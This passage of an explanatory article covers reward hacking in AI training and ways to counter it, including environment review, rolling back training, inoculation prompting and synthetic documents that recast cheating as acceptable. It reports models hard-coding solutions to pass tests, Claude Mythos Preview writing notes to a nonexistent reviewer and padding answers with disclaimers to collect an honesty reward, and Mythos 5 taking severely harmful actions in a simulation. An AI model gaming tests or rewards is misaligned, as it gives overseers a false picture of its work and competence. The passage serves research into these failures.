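The most direct approach is to prevent the cheating, and this works well in simple environments. When Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in their environments, the models neither cheated nor became more misaligned. Prevention is much harder at the scale of a commercial training run. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than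 they should have.

Developers can also undo training by returning to an earlier copy of the model. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and was adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from an earlier copy. This works only if somebody notices the habit in time. Anthropic did not detect an earlier model's tendency to cheat, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

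Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some cheating will get through. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training instructions to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. When developers later remove the instruction, the model shows less of the behaviour than it otherwise would. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. It cheated as much as before, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated.

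In normative logic, the instruction is a permission that overrides a prohibition. A manager who is allowed to take an item home from the shop is not stealing, and likewise a model that cheats with permission is not breaking a norm. Training then rewards obedience to an unusual instruction, which would make the model less likely to associate reward with misconduct. This is an interpretation, but it fits the finding that the same actions and rewards led to different results.

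Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could grant the permission once, before training. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. Yet after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

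That comparison is based on only four runs with documents and five without, but the two sets of scores do not overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so a difference this clear would arise by chance about once in 126 times. In another test, documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, did make cheating models reason more like consequentialists. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but may fail to break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models learn in pretraining. They tested one model in one environment, and more text might work better.

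Inoculation prompting also has limits. When Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions on a small Olmo model, it learned to cheat under all of them, and fastest when told to cheat. In two of the evaluations, misconduct was most frequent with inoculation prompts, and they did not see the clear benefit that Anthropic had reported. Jose (2026) found in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* that more complex traits require more specific prompts. Developers with only a general idea of what they want to prevent may do no better with inoculation than with other changes to training.

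More safety training also seems to help, although the evidence comes mostly from the company that uses it. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, and it thinks this may explain some of the improvement in its newer models. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.
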